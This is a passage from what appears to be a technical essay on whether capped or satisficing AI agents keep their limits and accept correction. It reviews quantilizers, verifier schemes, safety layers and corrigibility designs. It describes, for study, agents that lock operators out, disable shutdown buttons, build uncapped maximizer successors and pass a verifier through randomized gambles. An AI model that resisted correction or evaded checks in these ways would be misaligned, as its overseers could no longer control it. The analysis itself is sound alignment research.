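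A tie-break that favored the operators would have to depend on who was making the change. Hudson's modified goal does something similar for agents that maximize. It lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, which removes the motive to spend effort on disabling buttons or hiding evidence. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting updates that arrive through the designated channel. The agent does the same work as before but prefers to accept these updates. It could still prevent an update if doing so didn't reduce its reward, so Hudson recommends making sure that any interference with the update channel reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

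If designers added the same bonus to a satisficer's utility, it would have no effect, since min(9.5 + δ, 9) is still 9. They would have to make it a separate tie-break rule that the agent applied only to options that had already passed the threshold. Even then, the rule could not make the agent accept the early stop, because that option is worth only 4 and the rule would not apply to it, while resisting is worth 9 or more.

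## Designs that give the agent a reason to keep its cap

A satisfied satisficer gives up its cap, or lets a stranger remove it, because neither change takes it below its threshold. Designers who want the cap to last have to make the agent count the loss of the cap against an option. Several proposals do this, but most leave some way around the cap that the agent has no reason to avoid.

### A ceiling as well as a floor

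The simplest repair is to add a second threshold, so that the agent accepts an option only if its expected utility lies between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 9 and 11 clips, the agent would accept the workshop, which has an expected utility of 9.5, and refuse to become a maximizer, because the expected utility of 600,000 is above the upper limit.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* places this agent in the wider class of agents that maximize f(E[U]), where f rises over some values of E[U] and falls over others. Armstrong's proof that a satisficer may copy a maximizer requires an f that never falls. This agent's f drops to zero at the upper limit, so the option a maximizer would choose can score zero.

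Armstrong's example has three actions, a0, a5 and a10, which give utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The function f is 1 when expected utility is between 4 and 6, and otherwise 0. One action will disappear at random, and the agent will then choose between the other two. If it has to fix its choices in advance, it has eight policies, and only these two are acceptable:

| Actions left | First policy | Second policy |
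|---|---|---|
| a0 and a5 | a0 | a5 |
| a5 and a10 | a5 | a10 |
| a10 and a0 | a10 | a0 |
| Average utility | 5 | 5 |

The other six policies average either 3.33 or less, or 6.67 or more. Both acceptable policies make circular choices. The first takes a0 over a5, a5 over a10, and a10 over a0. An expected utility maximizer ranks its options in a single order, so it would never have circular preferences. It could make these choices by chance if it were indifferent among all three actions, but then it would find the six unacceptable policies just as good. The agent therefore cannot get what it wants by becoming a maximizer, whatever utility function it adopts.

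The agent may still want to turn itself into something else. In this example it can wait to see which action disappears, take a5 if it can, and otherwise toss a coin between a0 and a10. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, an agent left with 0 and 4 can't get above 4, while the circular policy still averages 5. The agent would rather bind itself to that policy beforehand, much as Sally would rather commit to refusing the first prize. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to change into something else very quickly.

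The upper limit can also fail to stop the agent from becoming a maximizer, because it applies to an average. The paperclip agent could leave its workshop idle and hold a lottery that gives it a 1 in 60,000 chance of becoming a maximizer. Conversion is worth 600,000 clips, so the lottery is worth 10 clips on average, which the design allows. Any chance between about 1 in 66,700 and 1 in 54,500 would also be allowed. Armstrong acknowledges that the design permits a random mixture of an extreme policy and an inefficient one.

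Because an agent can't make fewer than zero clips, a ceiling of 11 on its average means its chance of ending up with a million or more is at most 11 in a million. This is a strong guarantee against too many clips, but it doesn't rule out other dangers. The agent could still seize every factory in the country, make a million clips and melt all but ten. Armstrong grants that the agent can follow a maximizer's kind of policy and add some deliberate waste, and concludes that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

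A limit on the variance, which the discussion also proposes, would rule out the lottery. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the number of clips from its mean, is 4.75 for the workshop and about 10 million for the lottery. The plan to melt the surplus would still pass, since it reliably ends with ten clips. A successor that maximizes staples and leaves the workshop alone would also pass, because the ceiling applies only to clips.

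The design does avoid one fault of the bounded-utility maximizer. A reader worried that the agent would gather resources endlessly to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong replied that nothing requires it to. An expected utility of 9.5 is already in the range, and a small doubt about the agent's sensors might lower it to 9.4, which is also in the range.

Information is more of a problem. If the workshop has finished and the agent opens the storeroom, it will find either ten clips or none. Finding none would take its expected utility out of the range, so it has a reason to leave the door shut. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to keep its confidence in a claim between 0.4 and 0.6, and so should not watch a video that would settle the matter. If its confidence is 0.3, it could have an idiot watch the video and describe it vaguely, hoping that this moves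 its confidence into the range.

### Caring about the cap itself

A ceiling on clips discourages conversion only indirectly. A more direct approach is to have the agent prefer, among acceptable modifications, the ones that keep its cap. The following rule is a sketch for illustration, not a published design:

1. Discard every option whose expected utility is below the threshold.
2. Of the options that remain, discard those that would leave an uncapped agent running, unless all of them would.

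Both rows of the paperclip table pass the first step, but only the workshop passes the second. The million clips make no difference, because the first step ignores everything above 9 and the second doesn't count clips. The rule also gives the agent a reason to keep its cap in cases where an instruction to change only for a strict gain would not. If a broken machine takes the agent below its threshold and either a capped or an uncapped redesign would bring it back up, the agent chooses the capped one. If the agent notices that a failing memory chip is about to erase its cap, it has a reason to replace the chip.

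The rest of the analysis of this rule is also original, except where it names a source. One weakness is the order of the steps. If the workshop burns down and no capped option is worth 9 clips, only conversion is left after the first step, so the agent converts. Designers could put the cap first, so that the agent would accept fewer than 9 clips rather than give up its cap. That order seems better for a safety device, though it also strengthens any motive to stop operators from changing the cap.

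The second step also needs care, because options rarely make the cap's survival certain. If the agent takes whichever option gives the cap the best chance of surviving, it has the same incentive as a bounded-utility maximizer to pursue tiny increases in probability, and may build a bunker around its own computer. If a 99% chance is enough, the small risks add up over repeated reviews. A third version restricts only the agent's own actions, forbidding it to remove its cap or build anything uncapped. That avoids both problems, but gives the agent no reason to replace the failing chip.

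The closest published work to this design is probably *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, a 2024 paper on how to bias a self-modifying system strongly against changing its top-level goals without constraining it too tightly. It proposes a "metagoal", a goal about the system's other goals, based on the contraction mapping theorem. By this theorem, if a step always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to a single end point, wherever it starts. For example, if each redesign changed the system's goals at most half as much as the one before, the total change could never be more than twice the first. Such a metagoal could slow the drift of a cap, but it would have to be in place before the first large change, because a single change is enough to delete the cap.

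### What counts as capped?

Any rule about caps needs a definition of what counts as having one. This is easy for the agent's own program but harder for the subagents it creates. A satisficer with a threshold of 10³⁰ clips literally has a cap, and a reader of Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* asked why a limited maximizer wouldn't propose one as its subagent. Requiring every successor's threshold to be no higher than the agent's would rule out that subagent, but also the threshold of 10 that Sally needs.

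Helpers and tools are harder to handle. Arbital suggests that a mild agent could be allowed to build another agent of the same mildness, and that any optimizing processes it starts, inside itself or in its surroundings, should count toward its own total. Someone would then have to measure all of these processes, even one as simple as a thermostat. A program that finds the cheapest supplier of wire is a small maximizer, and most useful software contains many of these. The agent can hardly work if the rule forbids them all, but if the rule permits small ones, the agent can combine them into a large one.

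Even with an agreed definition, checking a successor against it has a mathematical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure can decide, for every candidate successor, whether it would be a strict improvement on the present agent. The result is close to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any nontrivial question about what programs do, such as whether a program stays capped. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the checking procedure on itself, and is good if the procedure rejects it and bad if the procedure accepts it. The equivalent for caps is a successor that drops its cap if the checker approves it and keeps its cap otherwise.

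The agent could still check successors by approving only those that come with a proof that they are capped. It would reject many harmless designs, but it would lose little by doing so if its present design is good enough. However, the proof would show only that a successor meets the definition of "capped" that the designers wrote down.

The theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* requires that any action could, in some possible situation, lead to any outcome. Whether it applies to an agent's preference about its own design therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. The theorem can apply to a preference that a capped agent be running on Friday, because an agent could delete its cap on Monday and have it restored on Wednesday. It doesn't apply to a ban on deleting the cap, since deleting the cap can't lead to "the agent never deleted its cap"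 in any situation. This means only that the theorem doesn't prove the ban unstable.

### Doing as little as possible

A satisficer that ranks acceptable options by effort and side effects will keep its cap if it counts its successors' work and side effects as its own. The usual objection is that such an agent still optimizes without limit, minimizing effort and side effects instead of maximizing clips.

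Arbital makes this objection about an AI that paints a car while disturbing the rest of the world as little as possible. Such an AI would try as hard as it could to reduce its impact to zero. It might hide the new paint from the neighbors so that it didn't affect their day. Any measure of impact probably has flaws, and an agent that searches for the lowest possible score is likely to find them. Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to get its impact fairly low and then stop. On that view, a low-impact penalty, a mild way of choosing and a small, achievable goal should be used together, because each has failures that the others might prevent.

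Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* approaches side effects through the interests of other agents. Armstrong had in mind a satisficer in the everyday sense, one that tries to achieve a goal without making huge changes to the world and whose threshold depends on how hard the goal is. Two of the properties Armstrong wanted are that a satisficer with utility u should not effectively help a u-maximizer and should not effectively resist a u-minimizer. A paperclip satisficer with these properties would not give much help to a machine that was turning the Earth into paperclips, or put up much resistance to one that was melting paperclips down. The first property bears directly on whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer, since building a u-maximizer is about the most effective way to help one.

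An ordinary satisficer has neither property. One reader objected that if a minimizer threatened its threshold, the satisficer would use everything it had to stop the minimizer. Armstrong agreed that the standard definition allows this and said it was the kind of behavior to avoid. Another idea in the post is to test for restraint by giving the agent imaginary destructive powers that it could use without giving anything up, and seeing whether it uses them.

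### The designer and the verifier

Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) proposes producing such an agent by setting two maximizers against each other. The first goal, u, must have an upper limit that is easy to reach. In Armstrong's example, u is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 if none does, and the agent can easily make ten. The second goal, v, could be almost anything.

The designer is an agent that maximizes u − v but does not yet know what u and v are. It can affect the world only by writing the plan for a satisficer, which will receive u afterward. A verifier then decides whether the satisficer is built. The verifier maximizes εu + v for a small ε, so it cares mainly about v. It decides as if it will itself be released into the world later, when it will want nearly all available resources for v.

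Suppose ε is 0.01. The changes in u and v in the table are invented, and compare each proposal with building nothing.

| Proposed agent | Change in u | Change in v | Designer's gain | Verifier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ten clips and stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Seizes factories to be sure of a clip | 1 | −50 | 51 | −49.99 |
| Makes a clip, then works for v | 1 | 50 | −49 | 50.01 |

The verifier vetoes the second proposal, which the designer would like best, and the designer won't propose the third, even though the verifier would prefer it. The modest agent is the only proposal that both will accept. Since the designer doesn't know what v is, it has to find a plan that hardly disturbs any of the goals v might be. An unbounded maximizer would use up resources that most of those goals need, so the verifier would block it.

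The limit on u is essential. If every clip added 1 to u, a maximizer that made a million clips would be worth 10,000 to the verifier even with u multiplied by the small ε, and the verifier might accept a large loss of v in exchange.

One reader of *Creating a satisficer* thought the scheme tried to get a useful result from ignorance, when the result really depended on the choice of which goals v could be. Armstrong accepted the description but answered that ignorance can produce useful results, as when an agent that doesn't yet know its goal gathers resources and keeps its options open. The same reader pointed out that the scheme limits good side effects along with bad ones. A mail robot might skip a delivery to save one blind pedestrian from a truck, but not to save two, because so large a benefit would have kept anyone from building it. Another commenter suggested that a simple penalty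 would work as well. The agent would maximize E[u] − (E[v] − v₀)², where v₀ is the expected value of v if the agent does nothing, and the penalty could be summed over many goals.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who commented as "jessicata", had a more damaging objection. Taylor first doubted that the scheme would protect people unless human values, or something close to them, were among the possible goals. Armstrong replied that destroying human values on a large scale means killing or neutralizing people. That would make it easier for an agent with almost any goal to take over the world, so it would change the expected value of v and fail the test.

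Taylor then described a satisficer that passes the test and still hands control of the world to a maximizer. It randomly chooses whether to build a maximizer of εu + v or one of εu − v, with odds that leave the expected value of v unchanged. In the simplest case, the first maximizer would raise v by 100 and the second would lower it by 100, so a fair coin keeps the average the same. Either maximizer makes the paperclip. The designer's gain is 1 and the verifier's is 0.01, exactly as for the agent that makes ten clips and stops. By varying the goals and the odds, the satisficer could do this for almost every v at once, and the chosen maximizer would very probably have no regard for human values.

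The coin toss passes the verifier because extreme results on either side cancel in the average, which is also why the lottery passes an upper limit on expected clips. The squared penalty fails too, since it depends on the expected value of v. Armstrong's post recommends a "soft minimum" across the possible goals, which gives more weight to whichever goal does worst, but that doesn't help if every goal's average stays the same.

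### Quantilizers

Taylor's own design restricts how probable the agent can make any action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing. The designers first choose a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. It might record how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent then does the following:

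1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, such as the top 1%.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Keeping only a fraction q of actions raises the probability of each one kept by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose an agent has a million equally likely plans for getting paperclips, and the one that ranks first, because it is expected to yield the most clips, is to build a maximizer. With q at 0.01, the agent keeps the top 10,000 plans and picks one at random, so its chance of building the maximizer is 1 in 10,000. A maximizer choosing from the same list would certainly build it, and a satisficer with a threshold of 9 would be allowed to build it.

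The same factor limits harm. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected utility.

A quantilizer has a reason to reject conversion that a satisficer lacks. Arbital describes quantilizing as what an agent would do if an adversary could make some outcomes terrible, subject to a limit on the average damage under ordinary behavior. Suppose the limit is one clip. The adversary can put all the damage on the one plan in a million that builds a maximizer, so that plan loses a million clips. Choosing it for certain is then worth 600,000 − 1,000,000 = −400,000 clips, whereas an agent that chooses it once in 10,000 times loses at most 100 clips on average. An agent that reasons this way avoids betting everything on one unusual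 plan, such as handing its decisions to a maximizer. As MIRI puts it, maximizing "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize".

*When to use quantilization*, a forum post, examines when this guarantee is the right one to want. It divides an action's value into the part the designers wrote down and a hidden part they forgot. If the hidden part can only be harmful, and is mild on average under the base distribution, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. The harm is expected to be mild on average because a teacher may forget to mention some mistakes, but probably not the ones they make all the time in their own demonstrations. If hidden losses have a known limit, the agent may do better to optimize. If hidden effects can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. According to the post, a general-purpose autonomous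 agent probably wouldn't meet the conditions for quantilizing, and experiments are needed to find out whether useful narrower tasks do.

It also shows that an agent that maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on one fixed action. This is a weakness of the penalty, because the hidden loss from a single action has no limit. A quantilizer stays safe partly because it can't settle on one action.

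How often a quantilizer might build a powerful optimizer depends on its base distribution. If that distribution comes from the staff of an AI company, one plan in a thousand might involve building such an optimizer, and a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might then build one up to 10% of the time. If one plan in a hundred did, the limit would be 100%. An engineer who wants a low limit has to know how often the source of the data does something dangerous, including dangerous things that look ordinary.

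A further difficulty is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as Taylor showed. A small chance of conversion builds up over many decisions, as it does for a satisficer that picks at random. Long plans are worse. Suppose building a maximizer takes three steps, and a person would take each one 1% of the time and so complete all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of whole plans would build one at most 1 time in 10,000. But if it samples from the top 1% of actions separately at each step, it can become certain to take every step and build the maximizer.

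The obvious remedy is to quantilize over whole policies. But SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, points out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so a simple version soon becomes impossible to compute. There is also no standard way to train a quantilizer, which one of the people behind *Risk-Averse AIs* called an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. Arbital adds that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend not to achieve them, because it avoids steering the future too firmly in any direction.

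### Aspirations

SatisfIA, a project led by the physicist and mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to remove maximization from the agent's goal altogether. The project rejects satisficing because a satisficer would "still be happy to maximize". Its agents instead have "aspirations", which are ranges that certain quantities should fall within. The project's example is a climate-managing AI told to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output. In the basic version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target.

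An upper limit seems less arbitrary for a planet's temperature than for paperclips. A planet can be too warm or too cold, so people want both limits, whereas the paperclip agent's cap excludes outcomes that rank higher under its own utility function.

The team saw at once that a target for an average invites extreme gambles. An agent that had to restore the preindustrial temperature could meet its target by choosing at random, with the right odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm tries to avoid this by working step by step. At each step the agent picks two candidate actions, one expected to fall short of the target or just meet it, and one expected to meet or exceed it, and mixes them so that the average is right. With a target of 10 clips, it might combine a normal shift worth 9.5 with a longer one worth 11.5:

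0.75 × 9.5 + 0.25 × 11.5 = 10

It then sets itself a new target for whatever situation follows. If its model of the world is correct, the expected total matches the intended total.

Idling with a 1 in 60,000 chance of conversion also averages 10, so the outcome depends on how the agent picks its candidates. Dima and colleagues use scores for several kinds of risk. One score, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given situation. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, which might be learned by watching people do similar work. An uncapped agent with a large factory would presumably score badly on both.

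The agent draws candidates at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−β × risk), where β sets how strongly risk counts. It doesn't simply take the candidate with the lowest risk score, because that would exploit any errors in the scores. If conversion has a risk score of 5, the workshop has a score of 1 and β is 2, the agent is about 3,000 times as likely to draw the workshop. Dima and colleagues consider the randomness a safeguard in itself, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". How unlikely a random action is to lead to conversion again depends on how many of the adequate actions do.

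It is hard to write a score that keeps an agent from going to extremes. SatisfIA illustrates this with an agent that has a week to bring home fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One score was meant to keep the agent's targets away from the extremes of what was possible, but minimizing it made the agent harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. A similar score for its daily actions made it procrastinate for four days, so it had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Minimizing the sum of the two scores still made it harvest the maximum on the first day. The team attributes these results to scores that take only one step ahead into account, and has developed others that cover more steps.

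The algorithm can also make a satisficer stricter over time, the reverse of what Armstrong feared. Dima and colleagues consider an agent that starts as a satisficer, with a range running from a lower limit to the highest total it could achieve. The ranges tend to shrink as the agent passes targets from one step to the next, and the top of a later range may be well below the highest total it could then achieve. In that case the agent has ruled out maximizing, though nobody gave it an explicit ceiling.

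But this happens within a fixed program that the agent cannot edit. SatisfIA assumes that designers hard-code the decision algorithm, keep it separate from anything the system learns, and treat the agent as separate from its environment. An agent that can't change its cap doesn't need a reason to keep it. A footnote in the project's 2024 summary says the agent could still get another agent to maximize. The researchers think they might need an additional rule against causing others to maximize, but they describe this as beyond the project's scope "at the moment".

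### Heitzig's return to soft maximizing

Heitzig's newest work moves partway back toward maximizing. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an agent that tries to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The agent doesn't need to know which goals people have. Someone who can choose any one of eight goals and be certain of attaining it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The measure combines power across people and over time, giving the most weight to the people with the least power.

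The agent maximizes this measure only softly. The probability that it takes an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the action leads to. A large β makes the agent nearly a maximizer, and a β near zero makes it act almost at random. Heitzig and Potham want β low enough to allow for errors, because their measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and a full maximizer would drive those to undesirable extremes.

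This goal makes the agent much less likely to choose some conversions. If a paperclip maximizer would leave that person with one attainable goal instead of eight, their power would fall from 3 bits to 0. If converting therefore lowered Q by 3 bits, and β were 5, the agent would be 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely to choose an action that left people's power intact as to convert. None of the other designs gives the agent a reason to care what a successor does to people.

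Yet the measure gives the agent no reason to keep β low. By the same reasoning as Armstrong's inequality, a successor that maximizes the measure more strictly should score at least as well on it. If raising β gained one bit, an agent with β at 5 would be 32 times as likely to raise it as to leave it alone. The designers have good reason to keep β low, since the measure may be wrong, but the agent judges its options by the measure and so doesn't share that reason. A satisficer likewise has no reason to keep its threshold, but it is indifferent to losing that limit, while the soft maximizer favors losing its own.

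Heitzig and Potham mention two variations that might help. The first uses human power as a constraint on some other task, for example by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, although sometimes no available action would satisfy this. The second makes the agent assume a small chance that it will turn into a random agent, or even one that minimizes human power. They suggest this to keep people from depending on the system too much, but it would also give the agent a reason to limit the damage a corrupted version of itself could do, whether or not it could prevent the corruption. They expect the agent to protect its own existence and functioning, and usually to let people pause it but not destroy it.

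| Design | What it rules out or makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits on expected utility | Certain conversion into a maximizer of the agent's own goal | Small chances of conversion, extreme but wasteful plans, maximizers of other goals |
| Two-step preference for the cap | Any successor the agent recognizes as uncapped, as long as a capped option is good enough | Uncapped helpers that the definition misses, and conversion when no capped option reaches the threshold |
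| Least effort or fewest side effects | Successors whose work and effects the measure includes | Flaws in the measure, and extreme efforts to lower the score |
| Designer and verifier | Plans that change the expected value of many other goals | A random choice between maximizers with opposite goals |
| Quantilizer | Making any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, in a single choice | Dangerous actions that are common in the base distribution, and risks that build up over many choices |
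| Aspirations | Expected totals outside the target range | Extreme actions that the risk scores miss, and maximizing by other agents |
| Soft maximization of human power | Successors that would greatly reduce people's power | A stricter maximizer of the same measure |

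## Whether an agent can keep its cap and still accept correction

An agent that prefers to keep its cap has a reason to stop people from changing it. But its operators may need to change it if they chose the wrong limit or the wrong goal.

### Three corrections

Suppose the paperclip agent needs 9 clips and expects 9.5 from its workshop. Among the options that reach 9, it prefers one that keeps its cap. Its operators are considering three corrections: lowering the cap to 5, raising it to 20, or replacing paperclips with staples. Each change would take effect only after the clips are in storage, so none would take expected utility below 9. The agent could block each change by locking a door, which uses no clips. Whether it does depends on exactly what it prefers to keep.

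| Correction | No preference about the cap | Prefers a cap of exactly 9 | Prefers a cap of some kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap to 5 | No reason to resist | Resists | No reason to resist |
| Raise the cap to 20 | No reason to resist | Resists | No reason to resist |
| Switch to staples, with a cap | No reason to resist | Resists | No reason to resist |
| Switch to staples, without a cap | No reason to resist | Resists | Resists |

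An agent that prefers a cap of exactly 9 resists even the reduction to 5, which would make it more modest. An agent that prefers a cap of some kind is easier to correct, but it would also let a stranger raise its cap to 10³⁰. If the changes came before production, the agent would have an additional reason to resist two of them, because a cap of 5 might leave it with only 5 clips and a switch to staples would leave it with none.

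The slack that made the satisficer tolerant is now a problem for its operators, because an agent that wants to keep its cap can give up its spare half clip to install locks. If its workshop were expected to make 95 clips, it could use nine-tenths of that output to defend the cap and still reach its threshold.

### Who makes the change

The main solution is to make the agent care about who changes the cap. It would avoid removing its own cap, but would not interfere with changes that arrive through an authorized channel, such as a signed command from its operators. It could then let them set the cap to 5 or 20, or switch its goal to staples, and still refuse to turn itself into a maximizer.

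On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a stronger form of corrigibility that includes "a positive preference not to self-modify if self-modification could lead to incorrigibility". Removing the cap would be such a modification, because the resulting maximizer would resist correction. Yudkowsky left this preference out of the basic definition, along with rebuilding a broken shutdown button, because people might prefer a passive AI. That reason applies better to the button, since an agent that declines to rewrite itself is already passive. The preference would cause trouble mainly if the agent counted changes it merely permits as its own, because it might then block an operator's edit that it expected to end its corrigibility.

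Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that helps show what a preference about sources has to change. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed to what it expects when it is, it will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

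Suppose an agent values keeping its present goal at 9 and being corrected at 5, and that pressing a button corrects it. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 7 and interfering is worth 8.6, so the agent interferes. If it counted interfering itself as a loss of more than 1.6, it would leave the button alone. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it.

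Designers could instead leave the agent unsure what its cap should be, so that it treats a request to change the cap as evidence about the right answer. Yudkowsky objects that the agent would consider only the answers its designers thought of. In Arbital's example, an agent that wants to make people happy is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. When people resist the opiates, it switches to stimulants, and it still won't let anyone turn it off. A paperclip agent that was unsure whether its cap should be 5, 9 or 20 might accept any of those and still resist a change to making staples.

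### Holtman's safety layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, revised 2020), Koen Holtman makes correction part of the goal that the agent protects.

Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car is worth 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 points afterward. An electric car is always worth 1 point. At each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6. An ordinary maximizer lobbies for a delay.

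The safety layer adds a one-time correction to the agent's score at the moment of the press:

correction = V(old goal, if it had continued) − V(new goal)

V is the total points the agent expects, with later points counting for less. As with utility indifference, the correction makes a press and no press worth the same to the agent. The agent calculates the size of the correction itself when the press happens, an idea Holtman credits to Armstrong. In Holtman's simulations, the agent with this layer built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones. It never lobbied, even when one act of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

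The agent's complete goal covers what to do both before and after the operators press a button. Pressing it therefore changes the agent's behavior without changing its goal, so the agent can protect the goal without resisting the press. A paperclip agent's goal might be "make 9 clips, or 5 if the operators press the button". But somebody has to write what the agent should do after the press before the agent starts. Holtman suggests writing that part so that the agent quickly accepts authorized updates, so nobody would have to specify a safe shutdown in advance.

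Holtman's proofs assume that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its goal intact, and that neither the rest of the world nor the scoring depends on which goal is in the agent's memory. If the world can react to the goal, the agent has an incentive to build a device that would sabotage electric car production if the agent ever had only the new goal. The agent will never have only the new goal, because it keeps its complete goal, but the device lowers V(new goal) in the formula and so raises the correction term. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and offers a more complex design that prevents it.

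The agent judges changes to itself by its present goal, so it avoids those that would make it act worse by that goal. It has no preference about changes that don't affect its actions. For example, the simulated agent was indifferent to raising the value of an electric car before the press from 1 to 1.5, which has no effect while petrol cars are worth 2. To simplify the proofs, Holtman added a tie-break that makes the agent pick, from its best actions, one that leaves its goal unchanged.

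Holtman designed the layer for maximizers, so we can only infer how it would affect a satisfied agent's cap. A bounded-utility maximizer's cap is part of its goal, so the tie-break would protect the cap whenever keeping it was at least as good as removing it. But a satisficer's cap is part of its decision rule. Removing the cap leaves the goal of making paperclips unchanged, so the tie-break as written would permit the removal. Designers would have to extend the tie-break to cover the decision rule. Holtman's model places that rule outside the world, where nothing can alter it.

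A penalty for self-modification would have to be enormous to have the same effect. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. When Holtman deducted 10,000 points for any change to the goal, the agent required 5,006 cars. That deduction would not deter a satisficer, because 600,000 expected clips minus 10,000 is still far above 9. A large penalty might also lead a maximizer to build elaborate defenses against giant meteorites or pay anyone who threatened to alter its goal.

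The layer leaves the agent indifferent to whether it presses or disables the button, so both acts need to carry a penalty. In the simulations, losing 1% of one step's output was enough to discourage both. For real systems, Holtman advises building the agent and the button so that either act would take substantial physical resources, and disabling the button would take as many as possible. A satisfied satisficer would ignore a 1% loss, since losing even 1% of its whole output would still leave 9.405 expected clips.

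### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Instead of correcting a single goal, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch as usable as it would otherwise be.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Avoid changing how achievable a range of other aims are.
5. Do the task, which has a bounded reward.

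The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its five goals, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety goals. Suppose approval has a weight of 100, the task has a weight of 1, and the task's reward is capped at 9 clips. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so skipping approval loses 200 points, while the task can add at most 9. Without the cap, the 600,000 expected clips from conversion would outweigh the 200 points, so the cap helps the operators keep control in this design.

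Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth. A second theorem covers repeated rounds in which the agent has learned the five measures imperfectly. It limits the probability of a failure, but its conditions are very demanding. Let γ be the value of a reward one round away compared with the same reward now, and let M be the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum reward. The theorem requires several safety margins to be larger than

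2Mγ/(1 − γ)

One of those margins is always smaller than the weight of the fourth goal, while M is more than four times that weight. Both can be true only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care very little about even the next round. The upper bound on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so the theorem is informative only for very short interactions or extremely small errors.

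A version that Nayebi presented at a workshop in January 2026 applies more directly to the cap, because it adds the agent's own five goals and their weights to what the fourth goal protects. The more an action changes the chance that the goals and weights stay the same, compared with doing nothing that round, the more points the agent loses. The table applies this rule to the paperclip agent, with invented probabilities. In the first two rows, the operators have an 80% chance of changing the cap if the agent does nothing.

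| Agent's action | Chance the cap stays the same if the agent does nothing | Chance after the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the operators proceed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lock the operators out | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Talk the operators into removing the cap | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the cap itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent loses points for causing a change or preventing one, but not for letting its operators make one. This is very close to the preference about sources that a capped agent needs. To work this way, the agent must compare the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If it instead compared the result with the present state of the world, as the 2025 version does for its other aims, it would lose points for letting its operators proceed.

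Nayebi's framework would therefore probably stop a satisfied agent from removing its own cap, although Nayebi does not discuss that case. The fourth goal averages over many aims, so with 100 of them, removing the cap might lower that goal's score by only a hundredth of a point before weighting. If removing the cap gains the agent nothing on its task, that small loss is enough to make it keep the cap. But Nayebi's agent is a maximizer with a bounded task, and a satisficer that accepted any total above a threshold could ignore the loss.

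The proofs also cover only agents whose sub-agents receive an exact copy of the five goals, so they leave out a satisficer that hands its work to an uncapped helper.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

The modified goal from Hudson's grid world comes from the Corrigibility Transformation, a method Hudson presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. The forum post *defining corrigible and useful goals* compares the method to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button, because the agent can freely refuse any update. The agent's reward for an action is the total reward it would expect from that action under the original goal if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus if it chooses to accept them. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and is indifferent to later rewards.

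Suppose that the original goal is to maximize E[min(U, 9)] and that running the workshop is worth 8.55. Disabling the update channel first would waste a little time and lower this to 8.50. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent's rewards are:

| Action | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Run the workshop | 8.55 | 8.65 |
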